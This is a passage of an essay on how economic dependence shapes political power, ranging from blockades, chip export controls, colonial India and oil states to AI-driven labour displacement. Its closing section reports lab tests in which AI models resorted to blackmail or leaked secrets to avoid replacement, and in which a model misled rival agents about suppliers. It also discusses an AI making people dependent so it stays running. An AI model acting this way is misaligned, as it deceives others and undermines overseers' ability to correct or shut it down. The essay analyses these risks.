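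The cable is good evidence that some officials wanted to damage the economy more than was needed to stop weapons. It does not show that security was a pretext, since a government can fear rockets and also hope that hardship will turn people against Hamas. If officials did hope for that, they did not get it. Hamas taxed goods smuggled through tunnels from Egypt, and it still governed Gaza 16 years later.

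Hamas led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people, and the war that followed destroyed most of Gaza's remaining productive capacity. According to UNCTAD, output in 2024 was 87 percent lower than in 2022. Israel says that its targets were military and that Hamas operated from homes, schools and hospitals. People in Gaza now depend on aid, and Israel controls most of the routes it arrives by. Many of Gaza's workshops and greenhouses no longer exist, so they can't restart as Germany's factories did once coal and food arrived.

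### American chips and Chinese AI

The United States is trying to limit China's capacity to build the most advanced AI models. Training these models takes thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the best ones. Washington has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022, and it also restricts sales of the machines that make them. The stated goal of the December 2024 rules was "impairing China's capability" to produce advanced chips, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

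Governments seldom state such an aim so openly. Washington officially justifies the controls on national security grounds and has not named a concession that would end them, so they are closer to a strategic embargo than to sanctions. They also differ from a blockade like Gaza's because they mainly stop a capacity from growing, much as some nineteenth-century rulers tried to keep out railways.

Chinese companies got round US export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres over the internet. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies using remote computing in this way (BIS, 2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant"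 computing power to a company with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, would reach it. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's computing across several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Because officials fear that buyers will pass the chips on, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

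It is too early to see the rule's effect, but companies have begun to plan for one. According to people familiar with the Chinese AI company Moonshot, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it usually releases a major model every six months and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A rival, Z.AI, has already missed its November date for a new flagship model. One source blamed this partly on American companies getting better at preventing distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a more capable one. The new rule could delay the model further. These are anonymous accounts and forecasts, and Z.AI has since released a smaller model that it says matches ones three or four times the size.

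### Local industries behind a blockade

The chip controls have also helped China's own chipmakers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. The research firm Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at 40 percent in 2025 and expected it to fall to about 8 percent in 2026, with the Chinese company Huawei at about 50 percent (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). The controls are not the only cause, because Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips by the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China.

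During the Napoleonic Wars, fighting and Napoleon's blockade disrupted France's trade with Britain, whose mills spun cotton far more cheaply than French ones. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) compares regions of the French Empire that this disruption protected to different degrees. Smugglers still brought in British goods, but the fighting pushed them onto longer routes, mostly through southern Europe, so British yarn became much harder to get in the north than in the south.

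The better-protected regions added more mechanised spinning capacity and kept their lead after peace returned. They also had higher industrial output per head until the second half of the nineteenth century. Juhász compares regions of the same empire, so the result does not just reflect the war's effect on France as a whole. But the comparison doesn't show whether France gained overall, since French buyers paid more for yarn while the mills were learning. Juhász warned in an American Economic Association article that the argument applies only to countries behind the technological frontier, and that companies can now move technology across borders much more easily.

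More recent attempts to replace imports have had patchier results. Iran made about 1.5 million vehicles in 2017. Foreign partners such as Peugeot left when the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, and production fell to about 0.8 million in 2019. By 2023 it had recovered to about 1.2 million, with more parts from Iranian suppliers. Russia's car output fell by two-thirds in 2022, after Western countries imposed sanctions and foreign carmakers left, and its best-known manufacturer sold cars without airbags for a time. Chinese brands soon took about half the market, so Russia still relied heavily on foreign suppliers.

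Russia did better with food. It banned many Western food imports in 2014, and its farmers then produced more pork, poultry and cheese. The economists Natalya Volchkova and Polina Kuznetsova estimated that higher prices cost each consumer about 3,000 roubles a year, and that most of this money went to Russian producers.

Advanced chips are harder to copy than cotton spindles. French mill owners could obtain British designs and hire British mechanics, but the most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and export controls keep these out of China. This is why Washington restricts the machines as well as the chips. The restrictions have so far slowed China's progress but not stopped it. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips, but analysts quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated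 Press story, say that training the best Chinese models still relies on Nvidia. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) draws the same distinction between running models and training them.

### Cheap supply without a ban

A country can lose productive capacity through cheap imports, the opposite of a blockade. In 1995 Haiti, under pressure from Washington and international lenders, cut its tariff on rice to 3 percent. Subsidised American rice undersold Haitian farmers, many of whom gave up growing it, and the country now imports most of the rice it eats. Bill Clinton, who had been president at the time, apologised in 2010 for his policy's part in destroying Haiti's capacity to feed itself. Poor families in the cities paid less for food, but when world rice prices soared in 2008, Haitians could not rely on their own harvests instead, and riots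 brought down the prime minister.

A seller can also deliberately use cheap or superior goods to keep a customer from developing its own, which is a form of the influence through trade that Hirschman described. In July 2025 US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling China a weaker Nvidia chip by saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Before the export controls, Nvidia's chips were so good that Chinese companies had little reason to buy from Huawei, so Huawei had fewer customers to learn from and less money to improve its chips.

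China's government evidently saw the danger, because it discouraged companies from buying the chips that the United States was again willing to sell. Demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply, so this policy leaves its AI companies with less computing power today but a better chance of managing without Nvidia later. Haiti's government was much less able to refuse cheap rice, since it needed foreign loans and many of its citizens were hungry.

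## Does a people's economic weight protect its political power?

Being productive has never been enough to give people political power. Slaves did nearly all the work on the sugar islands and had no rights. Pensioners in many democracies do no paid work, yet governments compete for their votes. Economic weight seems to protect people mainly when rulers need something from them and they can withhold it. Most of the statistical evidence comes from colonial India and from states that depend on oil revenue.

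### Wartime industry in India

The First World War gave Indian industry a few years of the protection that the colonial government had refused it. British factories turned to war production, and shipping became scarce and dangerous. In 1911 prices, India's imports from Britain fell from £60 million in 1913 to £18 million in 1918, then largely recovered by 1920. Bonfatti and Brey (2024), in *Trade Disruption, Industrialisation, and the Setting Sun of British Colonial Rule*, used this interruption to ask whether free trade had held Indian industry back and whether the lack of industry had helped Britain stay in control. They found that districts with larger falls in imports industrialised faster and kept their lead. Districts that industrialised faster because of the war were also more likely to support the Indian National Congress, the party that led India to independence in 1947.

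The article's abstract reports these results without percentages. A November 2020 working paper with the same title, Bonfatti and Brey (2020), describes the method and gives a figure for each step.

The war affected districts differently because they made different things. Imports of steel and locomotives fell especially far, for example, so a district with a steelworks lost more of its British competition than a district that grew tea. For each industry, Bonfatti and Brey calculated how much India's net exports to Britain (exports minus imports) rose between 1913 and 1917. They then worked out each district's exposure from the jobs its people had held in 1911:

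exposure = sum over industries of (district's workers in the industry ÷ district's population) × (rise in net exports ÷ India's workers in the industry)

If 2 percent of a district's people worked in cotton mills, and cloth imports fell by £10 for every mill worker in India, cotton would add £0.20 per inhabitant to the district's exposure. The average district's total exposure was £0.11 per inhabitant, or about 2 percent of annual income per head.

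Each extra pound of exposure raised the share of people working in industry by about 0.45 percentage points between 1911 and 1921. For the average district, that comes to 0.05 points, or 29 percent of the actual rise from 0.64 to 0.81 percent of the population. Bonfatti and Brey also give a figure of 40 percent for manufacturing alone, which excludes mines, plantations and food processing. Both shares are large, but the overall rise was very small, and even after the war fewer than one Indian in a hundred worked in this kind of industry.

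The exposed districts were still ahead in 1926 and 1936. If the war had only kept out cheaper goods, the new factories should have closed when British goods came back. Bonfatti and Brey think people had learned how to run them. Accidents per worker rose in the exposed districts during the war and then fell, as one would expect if new workers were getting used to the machines. The number of Indian managers and Indian-owned firms also grew, while the number of British ones did not. Juhász found something similar in French cotton spinning after Napoleon's blockade.

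### From factories to votes

Districts with more industry may be more rebellious for other reasons, such as having bigger towns. Bonfatti and Brey therefore looked only at the differences in industry that the war shock predicted. Their earliest measure of rebelliousness is a 1922 survey in which Congress asked its local members whether they favoured immediate civil disobedience. An extra percentage point of industrial employment, which would have more than doubled the industry of an average district, raised support by 54 percentage points. The war shock raised support by 6.8 points on average. The survey covers about 250 people, all of them already nationalists, in 92 districts, so it measures how militant they were and is weak evidence about the wider public.

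The 1937 provincial elections are better evidence of what the public thought, although most adults still could not vote. In single-member seats with a general, mostly Hindu electorate, an extra percentage point of industrial employment raised Congress's chance of winning by 6 points. It made no difference in Muslim seats, which Congress rarely won. The war shock gave Congress about 8 more of the 327 general seats, in an election it won by a landslide.

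In a summary of a later draft, Bonfatti and Brey again attribute 29 percent of the growth in industrial employment to the war, this time through lower imports alone, but the electoral effect rises from 6 to 14.3 points. The direction is the same in every version, but the size of the political effect evidently depends a good deal on the estimation method.

The method works only if trade fell for reasons outside India, and it probably did. Britain's exports to other countries fell too, and India bought more from Japan and the United States. The method also works only if the exposed districts would not have grown faster anyway, and the later summary reports no sign that they were pulling ahead before 1913. These districts had not been unusually rebellious in the past either. A district's exposure is unrelated to how many of its towns joined the 1857 uprising against British rule, though that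 was a very different kind of revolt.

The weakest assumption is that the war shock changed support for Congress only by changing how much industry a district had. A mill owner who had faced little British competition for several years had reason to resent its return, even if he had hired no new workers. His resentment would connect trade with nationalism without any growth in industry.

Bonfatti had earlier proposed that industry should matter because a break with Britain would have disrupted trade. This would have hurt anyone who exported raw cotton through the empire, but it might have helped manufacturers who competed with British goods. On this account, industry made Indians more rebellious by making them less dependent on Britain, not by making them richer. The behaviour of Indian businessmen is consistent with this. Many gave money to Congress, and of the 21 seats reserved for business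 in 1937, 12 went to Congress or its known sympathisers and 7 to its opponents. Congress's best-known business opponents were the Tatas, whose steelworks gained more than anyone else from government orders.

*Adjusting to Obsolescence* (Hai, 2024) reaches a related conclusion about the Swadeshi movement of 1905, which drew on anger at both colonial rule and the free trade that exposed Indian artisans to competition from British machines. It finds that communities that adjusted successfully to economic decline could become more politically active as a result. People who have just lost their living may have a stronger grievance, but they have less time and money for politics.

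If industry encouraged rebellion, Britain had a motive to discourage Indian industry. Bonfatti and Brey point this out, and add that Britain had a simpler motive to keep India's market open, since India bought 22 percent of British manufactured exports in 1911. Their results cannot show which motive guided policy, though the growth of Bombay's cotton mills is evidence that Britain did not fear Indian industry.

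### The Depression in the countryside

Most Indians worked on the land, and Congress could not have become a mass party without them. In *Forging a Non-Violent Mass Movement*, a draft marked incomplete, Bhavnani and Jha (2018) examine how the collapse of farm exports in the Great Depression affected their loyalties. In the average district, the value of export goods fell 47 percent between 1923 and 1933. About a third of districts gained, partly because Britain gave some Indian products, such as tea and tobacco, preferential access to its market.

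Bhavnani and Jha found that support for independence was highest in districts that had lost an intermediate share of their export income. Congress's share of the vote in 1937 peaked at around 60 percent in districts that had lost roughly 30 to 40 percent of that income. It was lower where losses were worse, and lower again where exports had grown. Party membership in 1946 followed a similar curve, with a peak at losses of 20 to 30 percent. These results don't fit the idea that poverty makes people obedient, which predicts the least support where losses were greatest, or the idea that hardship makes them rebel, which predicts the most support there.

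Bhavnani and Jha attribute the curve to how easily farmers could do without foreign buyers. Where losses were moderate, many could switch to food crops for the Indian market. They then had less use for the empire that kept trade open and the landlords who handled exports. Congress offered them land reform, which a democratic government could be trusted to carry out. People in districts that still relied on exports after the worst losses had nothing to gain from a party that promised to protect Indian industry from foreign trade. They were, if anything, a little more likely to vote, but less likely to vote for Congress.

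The draft infers this switching and does not observe it district by district. It measures who produced what in 1931, after the slump had begun, so it does not count farmers who had already given up export crops as exposed. Also, only a minority could vote in 1937, and most of the poorest labourers could not. It is reassuring that the 1946 membership figures, which do not have that problem, show the same curve.

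Factory owners supported Congress after their capacity had grown, and many farmers supported it after their income had fallen. Both groups had less to lose from a break with Britain, so they had become less dependent on Britain. Emerson's equation of power with dependence predicts their support for Congress, while the simple claim that economic weakness brings obedience cannot explain both cases.

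Britain's economic dependence on Indians does not fully explain India's independence. The Indian National Congress was organised down to the village level, and after 1920 its leaders had to show that they would give up positions and go to prison. Lawyers' share of its national committee fell from 65 percent in 1919 to 21 percent in 1923. When the British arrested some 60,000 organisers in August 1942, peaceful protest turned violent almost overnight. Britain left in 1947 partly because the Second World War had exhausted it.

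### Sugar factories in Java

A colonial government can also build productive capacity without giving people more political power. From 1830 the Dutch forced peasants in Java to set aside land for export crops. Villages around the new sugar factories had to grow cane and supply labour. At its height, the system provided more than a third of the Dutch government's revenue.

Dell and Olken (2017), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, compared places near the old sugar factories with other sites where the Dutch could plausibly have built them. The areas near the factories are more industrialised today, and people there are richer and have more schooling. They also found that villages just inside a factory's catchment area, which had to grow cane, have more schools and more village-owned land than villages just outside it.

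The comparison is between parts of Java, so it cannot show whether Java as a whole would have been better off without the Dutch. The peasants who did the forced work also saw little of the benefit their great-grandchildren got. But to produce sugar, the Dutch needed roads, railways and mills that other businesses could use later. This extraction lasted for decades without making the Javanese any harder to rule. Indonesia declared independence only in 1945, after Japan had driven the Dutch out.

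### When a state does not need its people's money

Rulers who need taxes have to deal with the people who can pay them. Medieval English kings called parliaments largely to get consent to new taxes, and members used the occasion to demand that the king put right their grievances. In the 1760s, American colonists refused to pay taxes set by a parliament in which they had no seats. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that rulers concede most to people who can move or hide their wealth, which gives a merchant who can sail away with his ships more bargaining power than a farmer who cannot move his land.

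Merchants in Kuwait had political power before oil and lost it afterward. The ruling family had lived partly on taxes from trade and pearl diving. When the ruler raised the pearling tax in 1910, several leading merchants left for Bahrain with their boats, and he gave way to get them back. In 1938 the merchants forced a later ruler to accept an elected council, though he dissolved it within months. Oil exports began in 1946, and the money went straight to the ruler, who no longer needed the merchants. They received contracts and land deals that made them much wealthier than their grandfathers. The political scientist Jill Crystal has described this as a tacit bargain in which the merchants gave up their claim to a share in government in return for wealth.

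The economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" in 1970 for governments, such as Iran's, that received large regular payments from abroad. Later writers argued more generally that a state funded by oil can leave its citizens untaxed and buy their support with jobs and subsidies, so it has little reason to give them a say. Some AI researchers now apply the same argument to states that might be funded by the output of machines.

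Michael Ross tested the argument in 2001 with data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even when he allowed for income and religion, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. Low taxes and high public spending seemed to be part of the reason. But oil states also spent more on their armed forces, and oil wealth did not move people into the skilled work that tends to go with democracy elsewhere.

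Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparisons like this mix the effect of oil with the effects of everything else that sets oil producers apart. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. They followed individual countries, in some cases from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals, and whether it fell behind neighbours without those resources. They generally found no harm to democracy, and in some tests resource wealth went with more democracy.

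Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 by splitting the same data at about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the oil, just as prices soared. Andersen and Ross agreed that oil had done little to prevent democracy before then, but found that afterwards it made dictatorships less likely to become democratic. Their argument is persuasive because the theory is about money that reaches the government, and before the 1970s a lot of the oil profit did not. However, they chose the dividing line knowing how the history had turned out.

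Other tests of the argument give different results. Kevin Tsui used oil discoveries, which depend partly on luck, and estimated in 2011 that finding 100 billion barrels leaves a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after three decades than it would otherwise have been. Very few countries have found that much. Markus Brückner, Antonio Ciccone and Andrea Tesei found in 2012 that rising oil prices made exporting countries somewhat more democratic. Anar Ahmadov combined the results of 29 studies in 2014 and found that oil was associated with less democracy on average, but that the relationship varied by region and by how researchers measured it.

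In a more recent objection, Benjamin Smith and David Waldner argued in 2021 that oil helped some tiny Gulf monarchies become separate states under British protection, when larger neighbours might otherwise have absorbed them. Qatar and Kuwait count as oil-rich dictatorships in the data, but on this argument they would be evidence that oil preserved small states and their ruling families, which is not quite the same as showing that it stopped citizens from winning power.

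There is fairly good evidence that since the 1970s, oil money in a government's hands has helped dictators stay in office, but little evidence that it brings down established democracies. The broader claim that oil makes countries undemocratic therefore looks too strong. It is less certain that people stop demanding a say when nobody taxes them. A rich dictator's survival does not show this, because oil money pays for police as well as subsidies.

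An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo tested the link with taxes more directly. In 2016 the provincial government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods of Kananga, a city where hardly anyone had paid such a tax before. Jonathan Weigel found that about 12 percent of owners in those neighbourhoods paid, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of nearly a third. Most of them had not paid, so being asked to pay seems to have been enough to increase participation. But the experiment measured only people's demands on the government, which the government may ignore.

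### Votes without economic weight

In the eighteenth century many people thought giving poor men the vote was dangerous, because whoever fed them would control how they voted. The English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications by arguing that the very poor had "no will of their own". In Britain, people who received poor relief could not vote until 1918.

This fear was reasonable where voting was public. In Chile, landowners could see how their resident farm workers voted until a 1958 reform introduced an effective secret ballot. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that right-wing parties had done much better in districts with many such workers, and that this advantage disappeared after the reform. Land prices in those districts also fell, which suggests that buyers had been paying partly for control over the workers' votes. The workers were as poor as before and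 still lived on the landowner's estate, but he could no longer punish them for how they voted.

Votes can also bring poor people benefits. Brazil's paper ballots required voters to write down a candidate's name or number, and many people with little schooling spoiled theirs. Electronic machines that showed candidates' photographs solved the problem. In 1998 only municipalities above a certain size got the machines, so Thomas Fujiwara could compare places just above the line with places just below it. The machines in effect gave the vote to about a tenth of the electorate, mostly poor people, without changing what these voters could produce. States where more people gained an effective vote went on to spend more on public health care, and fewer mothers with little schooling had underweight babies.

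Pensioners are a harder case to interpret. According to the political scientist Andrea Campbell, older Americans were not especially active in politics in the 1950s, before Social Security, the public pension, became generous. The pension gave them an income, time and something to defend. Poorer pensioners rely on Social Security most, and they are more likely than rich ones to vote or write letters because of it. Dependence on the state made pensioners more assertive because they could punish politicians who threatened their pensions. In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed moving part of Social Security into private accounts, but Congress never voted on the proposal, even though his own party controlled it.

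But many pensioners own homes and have savings, and most have children who would object to seeing them go hungry. Their pensions also come from other people's work, and a vote gives them a claim only on what their government controls, which may not be very much. Greek pensioners could vote just as American ones could, but Greek governments still cut pensions repeatedly after 2010 because the state had run out of money and its foreign lenders insisted.

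The right to vote doesn't guarantee equal influence either. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes in American policy between 1981 and 2002, and found that the wishes of average citizens made almost no difference after accounting for those of the affluent and of organised interests. Critics replied that the middle class and the affluent agree on most issues, and that when they disagree the affluent win only slightly more than half the time. In either case, voters with little money get what they want mostly when richer people want it too.

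Rights can disappear even while the people who hold them are economically important. Black farm workers grew much of the cotton in the American South, but from 1890 southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop them from voting. In Louisiana, registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. Planters needed these workers, which gave them a reason to keep them poorly paid and powerless, much as it had on the sugar islands. Federal law restored the vote in 1965, when machines were taking over the last of the cotton picking and black workers were losing their economic weight there. Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that southern politicians stopped resisting federal welfare programmes at about this time because planters no longer needed a dependent workforce. By then black southerners had allies elsewhere, including millions of black voters who had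 moved to northern cities, and a national government willing to enforce the law.

States have often extended rights to people they needed, and then left those rights in place. In February 1918, Britain gave the vote to the poor men who still lacked it, while it was relying on them as soldiers, and they kept it after the army shrank. Bhavnani and Jha note that Congress's leaders noticed that India, which had also sent soldiers, did not get the self-government it had been promised. The British case does not show that rights need no economic support, because the same men went on working and paying taxes, and could go on strike.

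Norway is the most encouraging example of a state that gets a large income from something other than its citizens' work. It was already a stable democracy when oil companies made their first big find there in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norway also taxes its people heavily, and nearly all of its schools, hospitals and businesses would stop without their work. There has not yet been a large democracy that needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their work.

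## Could AI erode human economic capacity in the same way?

AI could take away most people's economic independence, but probably for a different reason than planters did. Planters evicted farmers to get their labour, whereas a company that replaces its staff with AI no longer needs their labour and would save just as much money if they all found better jobs. This is competitive displacement, as happened to India's spinners when mills undersold them.

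People who control AI could also weaken everyone else's alternatives on purpose, and AI systems might do so in pursuit of their own goals. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly divide the dangers of AI into systemic risks that nobody intends, misuse by people, and misalignment, where an AI system pursues something its makers did not want. They expect most real cases to be mixtures. Economists have modelled competition from AI in some detail, and this competition may already be affecting hiring. There is much less evidence that anyone is using AI to make other people dependent, and almost none that AI systems are doing so for their own goals.

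### Competition that nobody directs

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because neither can run without them. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of the American economy, and consumers can spend mainly because employers pay them. If AI did the work, employers would spend that money elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

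AI could erode human economic capacity without anyone wanting it to. A company whose managers check every decision will be slower than a rival that leaves decisions to AI, so managers who would like to keep their staff may have to replace them or go out of business. Training an expert takes years, while a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers can handle. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow wage and safety laws for their workers, and few such obligations apply to software.

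People can lose productive capacity even before AI is good enough to replace them. If students and employers expect machines to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machines more necessary. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. American hospitals kept training them and were still short of radiologists nine years later. If they had taken his advice, they would have depended heavily on software that could not yet do the whole job.

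Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect large companies to begin replacing workers with AI by hiring fewer junior staff, which is easier than firing people. But senior staff start out as junior ones, so a company that does this for ten years may have nobody left who could take the work back from AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer and growth figures look excellent, but AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions and control more of its resources. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because businesses run by AI outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

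Each of these pressures is familiar from ordinary business. The claim that they would reinforce each other until people could no longer recover is much less certain. The paper supports it with reasoning and historical analogies, such as the tobacco industry's long campaign to shape both law and culture. Borri and colleagues found an early slowdown in job advertisements, but this is evidence only of weaker demand for workers.

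### Why gains from trade don't guarantee a living wage

People often answer such worries with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle is correct, but it guarantees less than it seems to.

Suppose Ana can write one report an hour or answer four letters. An AI system running on one chip can write 20 reports an hour or answer 20 letters. If Ana spends an hour answering four letters, she frees the chip for 12 minutes, which is enough time for it to write four reports. If she spent that hour on reports, she would write only one. It therefore makes sense to leave the letters to her, even though the AI answers them five times as fast.

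But nobody will pay Ana more for that hour than 12 minutes of chip time would cost.

| Rent for one chip, per hour | Most Ana can earn per hour | Per eight-hour day | Her living costs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 | $160 | $60 |
| $25 | $5 | $40 | $60 |
| $25, and food and housing get cheaper | $5 | $40 | $30 |
| $25, and the AI also answers letters twice as fast | $2.50 | $20 | $30 |

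In every row, Ana and the chip's owner can both gain from her answering letters, but in the second and fourth rows she still can't live on what she earns. Comparative advantage means only that she will do better by trading than by refusing, and if she has no land or savings, refusing leaves her with nothing. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point with horses, which people still keep, mostly for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

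However cheap chips become, the most Ana can earn in an hour will always buy four answered letters. She needs to spend that money on food and housing, though. If AI makes those cheaper as fast as it makes answering letters cheaper, she loses nothing. But their prices may fall more slowly, because food and housing require land and energy, which data centres also use.

This is one reason Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks wages could fall below what people need to survive. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) He also argues that AI could add so much labour that capital, rather than labour, would be in short supply. According to Drago and Laine, he puts the chance of wages falling that far at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These are one person's guesses, but the mechanisms behind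 them are standard economics.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Automation can raise wages for years before it lowers them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy where production takes many different tasks, from adding up numbers to walking over rough ground. Machines take over the tasks in order of how much computation they need. While some tasks still need people, the supply of workers limits production, so every new machine makes their work more valuable. But automation also crowds workers into the tasks that remain. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the result as a race between automation, which lowers wages, and investment in machines, which raises them.

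If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the stock of machines and *L* the number of workers, people stop being scarce when

Φ/(1 − Φ) ≥ *K*/*L*

In this model, one unit of machinery does as much as one worker on any task it can do. *K*/*L* starts at 4.6 in the paper's simulations. If nobody built any more machines, people would stop being scarce once machines could do about 82 percent of tasks. The other 18 percent would still need people but wouldn't employ everyone, so some people would have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage would fall to what a unit of machinery earns.

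| How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise along with output, which grows by about 2 percent a year |
| All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Many tasks at once, then a long tail of hard ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
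| 1 percent a year, but production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals | They peak after about 10 years, and people stop being scarce after 25 |

After the collapse in the 20-year scenario, the economy grows by 18 percent a year. Calculated from the paper's parameters, the final wage is a little over a third of the starting wage. The last row is the most worrying because automation is no faster there than in the first row. A scarce resource slows the building of new machines, so automation outpaces it even though some tasks always need people.

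Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay. He argues that people could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so competition cannot push total wages below their old level. Some workers could still lose a great deal even if total wages don't fall, and the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land or energy.

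The two models agree more than they seem to. The "old level" in Restrepo's proof is the level in an economy with no computing power, and the wage after the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is exactly what people would earn if they had no machines. In both, workers keep what they could produce unaided. They earn more than that today because machines are not much use without them, and they can lose this extra pay.

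Restrepo also explains why AI would take on part of every essential task, rather than leaving some tasks entirely to people as comparative advantage might suggest. If only people grew food, for example, the food supply would limit the growth of the whole economy as computing power expanded. Once AI shares in every essential task, a worker's pay depends on how much computing power it would take to replace them. Because computing power keeps expanding and the number of workers does not, the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, approaches zero even if nobody's pay falls.

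AI could take a long time to erode human economic capacity in this way. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second, and Restrepo uses estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. By these figures, the world's AI chips could replace between ten thousand and a million brains. This understates what AI can do, since models already perform many tasks with far less computation than a brain uses. But the paper also shows that if physical work needs enough computing, people could keep doing it and earning a share of national income for a very long time.

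People's power may depend less on how much they earn than on whether the economy needs their work. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but in his AGI economy it would carry on. Workers there might be better paid than they are now, but they could not get anything by going on strike.

### Owners who no longer need workers

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because productive people earn them money. A government builds schools partly because educated citizens pay more tax. If most of its income came from AI, it would lose that reason, much as some oil states have. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", and think it could be worse than what happened in oil states, because an oil state still needs people to run its army and bureaucracy.

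The evidence that oil makes governments less accountable is mixed, and some of Drago and Laine's examples count against a simple version of the theory. They quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still at 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that such rulers spend according to how threatened they feel. A government that doesn't need its people's work may therefore still look after them if it fears a revolt or an election. Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse through good government, but doubt that many countries could copy it.

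Another weakness is that AI may not produce the concentrated profits that oil does. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns until companies have built enough of it, and then no more than other kinds of capital. That would weaken the AI companies' position, though most of the income would still go to whoever owned the machines.

The intelligence curse is mainly a theory of neglect rather than deliberate erosion. In the bargaining formula, the planter gains from the farmer's eviction only because they produce more together than apart. Once machines can replace the farmer entirely, *S* equals *s* + *w*, and there is nothing left to bargain over. The planter may still want the farmer's land or vote, but no longer gains by making the farmer desperate for work. Employers therefore have the strongest motive to weaken workers' alternatives while automation is partial, when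 they still need some workers and can threaten to replace them.

Nobody has documented a government or company using AI to make the public poorer in order to control it. The nearest examples are companies acting against competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's access to its Claude models at short notice, after reports that its rival OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. This shows how quickly an AI supplier can use a customer's dependence. In 2024 an American court found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. Those payments show that a technology company will spend heavily to keep its rivals' products inferior. In both cases, other companies or the courts could respond.

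### AI systems with goals of their own

An AI system would have a reason to weaken people's alternatives to it if it wanted something they might refuse, such as being left running. A hospital that cannot treat patients without a particular system will hesitate to switch it off. The system could create this dependence without destroying anything, by being so useful that the hospital lets its other ways of working lapse, which to an outside observer would look the same as good service.

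Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that philosophers are poorly placed to say how likely AI systems are to seize power, since that depends on facts about future technology. But they can ask what would have to be true for people to lose power when AI systems gain it.

Laboratory tests give some reason for concern. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid being replaced or to reach their goals. In 2026 the testing company Andon Labs had models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.6, told to make as much money as possible, sent rivals who asked for advice to expensive suppliers and kept the cheap ones to itself. It made its rivals' alternatives worse in a small way, although those rivals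 were other AI models and people had given it the goal it was pursuing.

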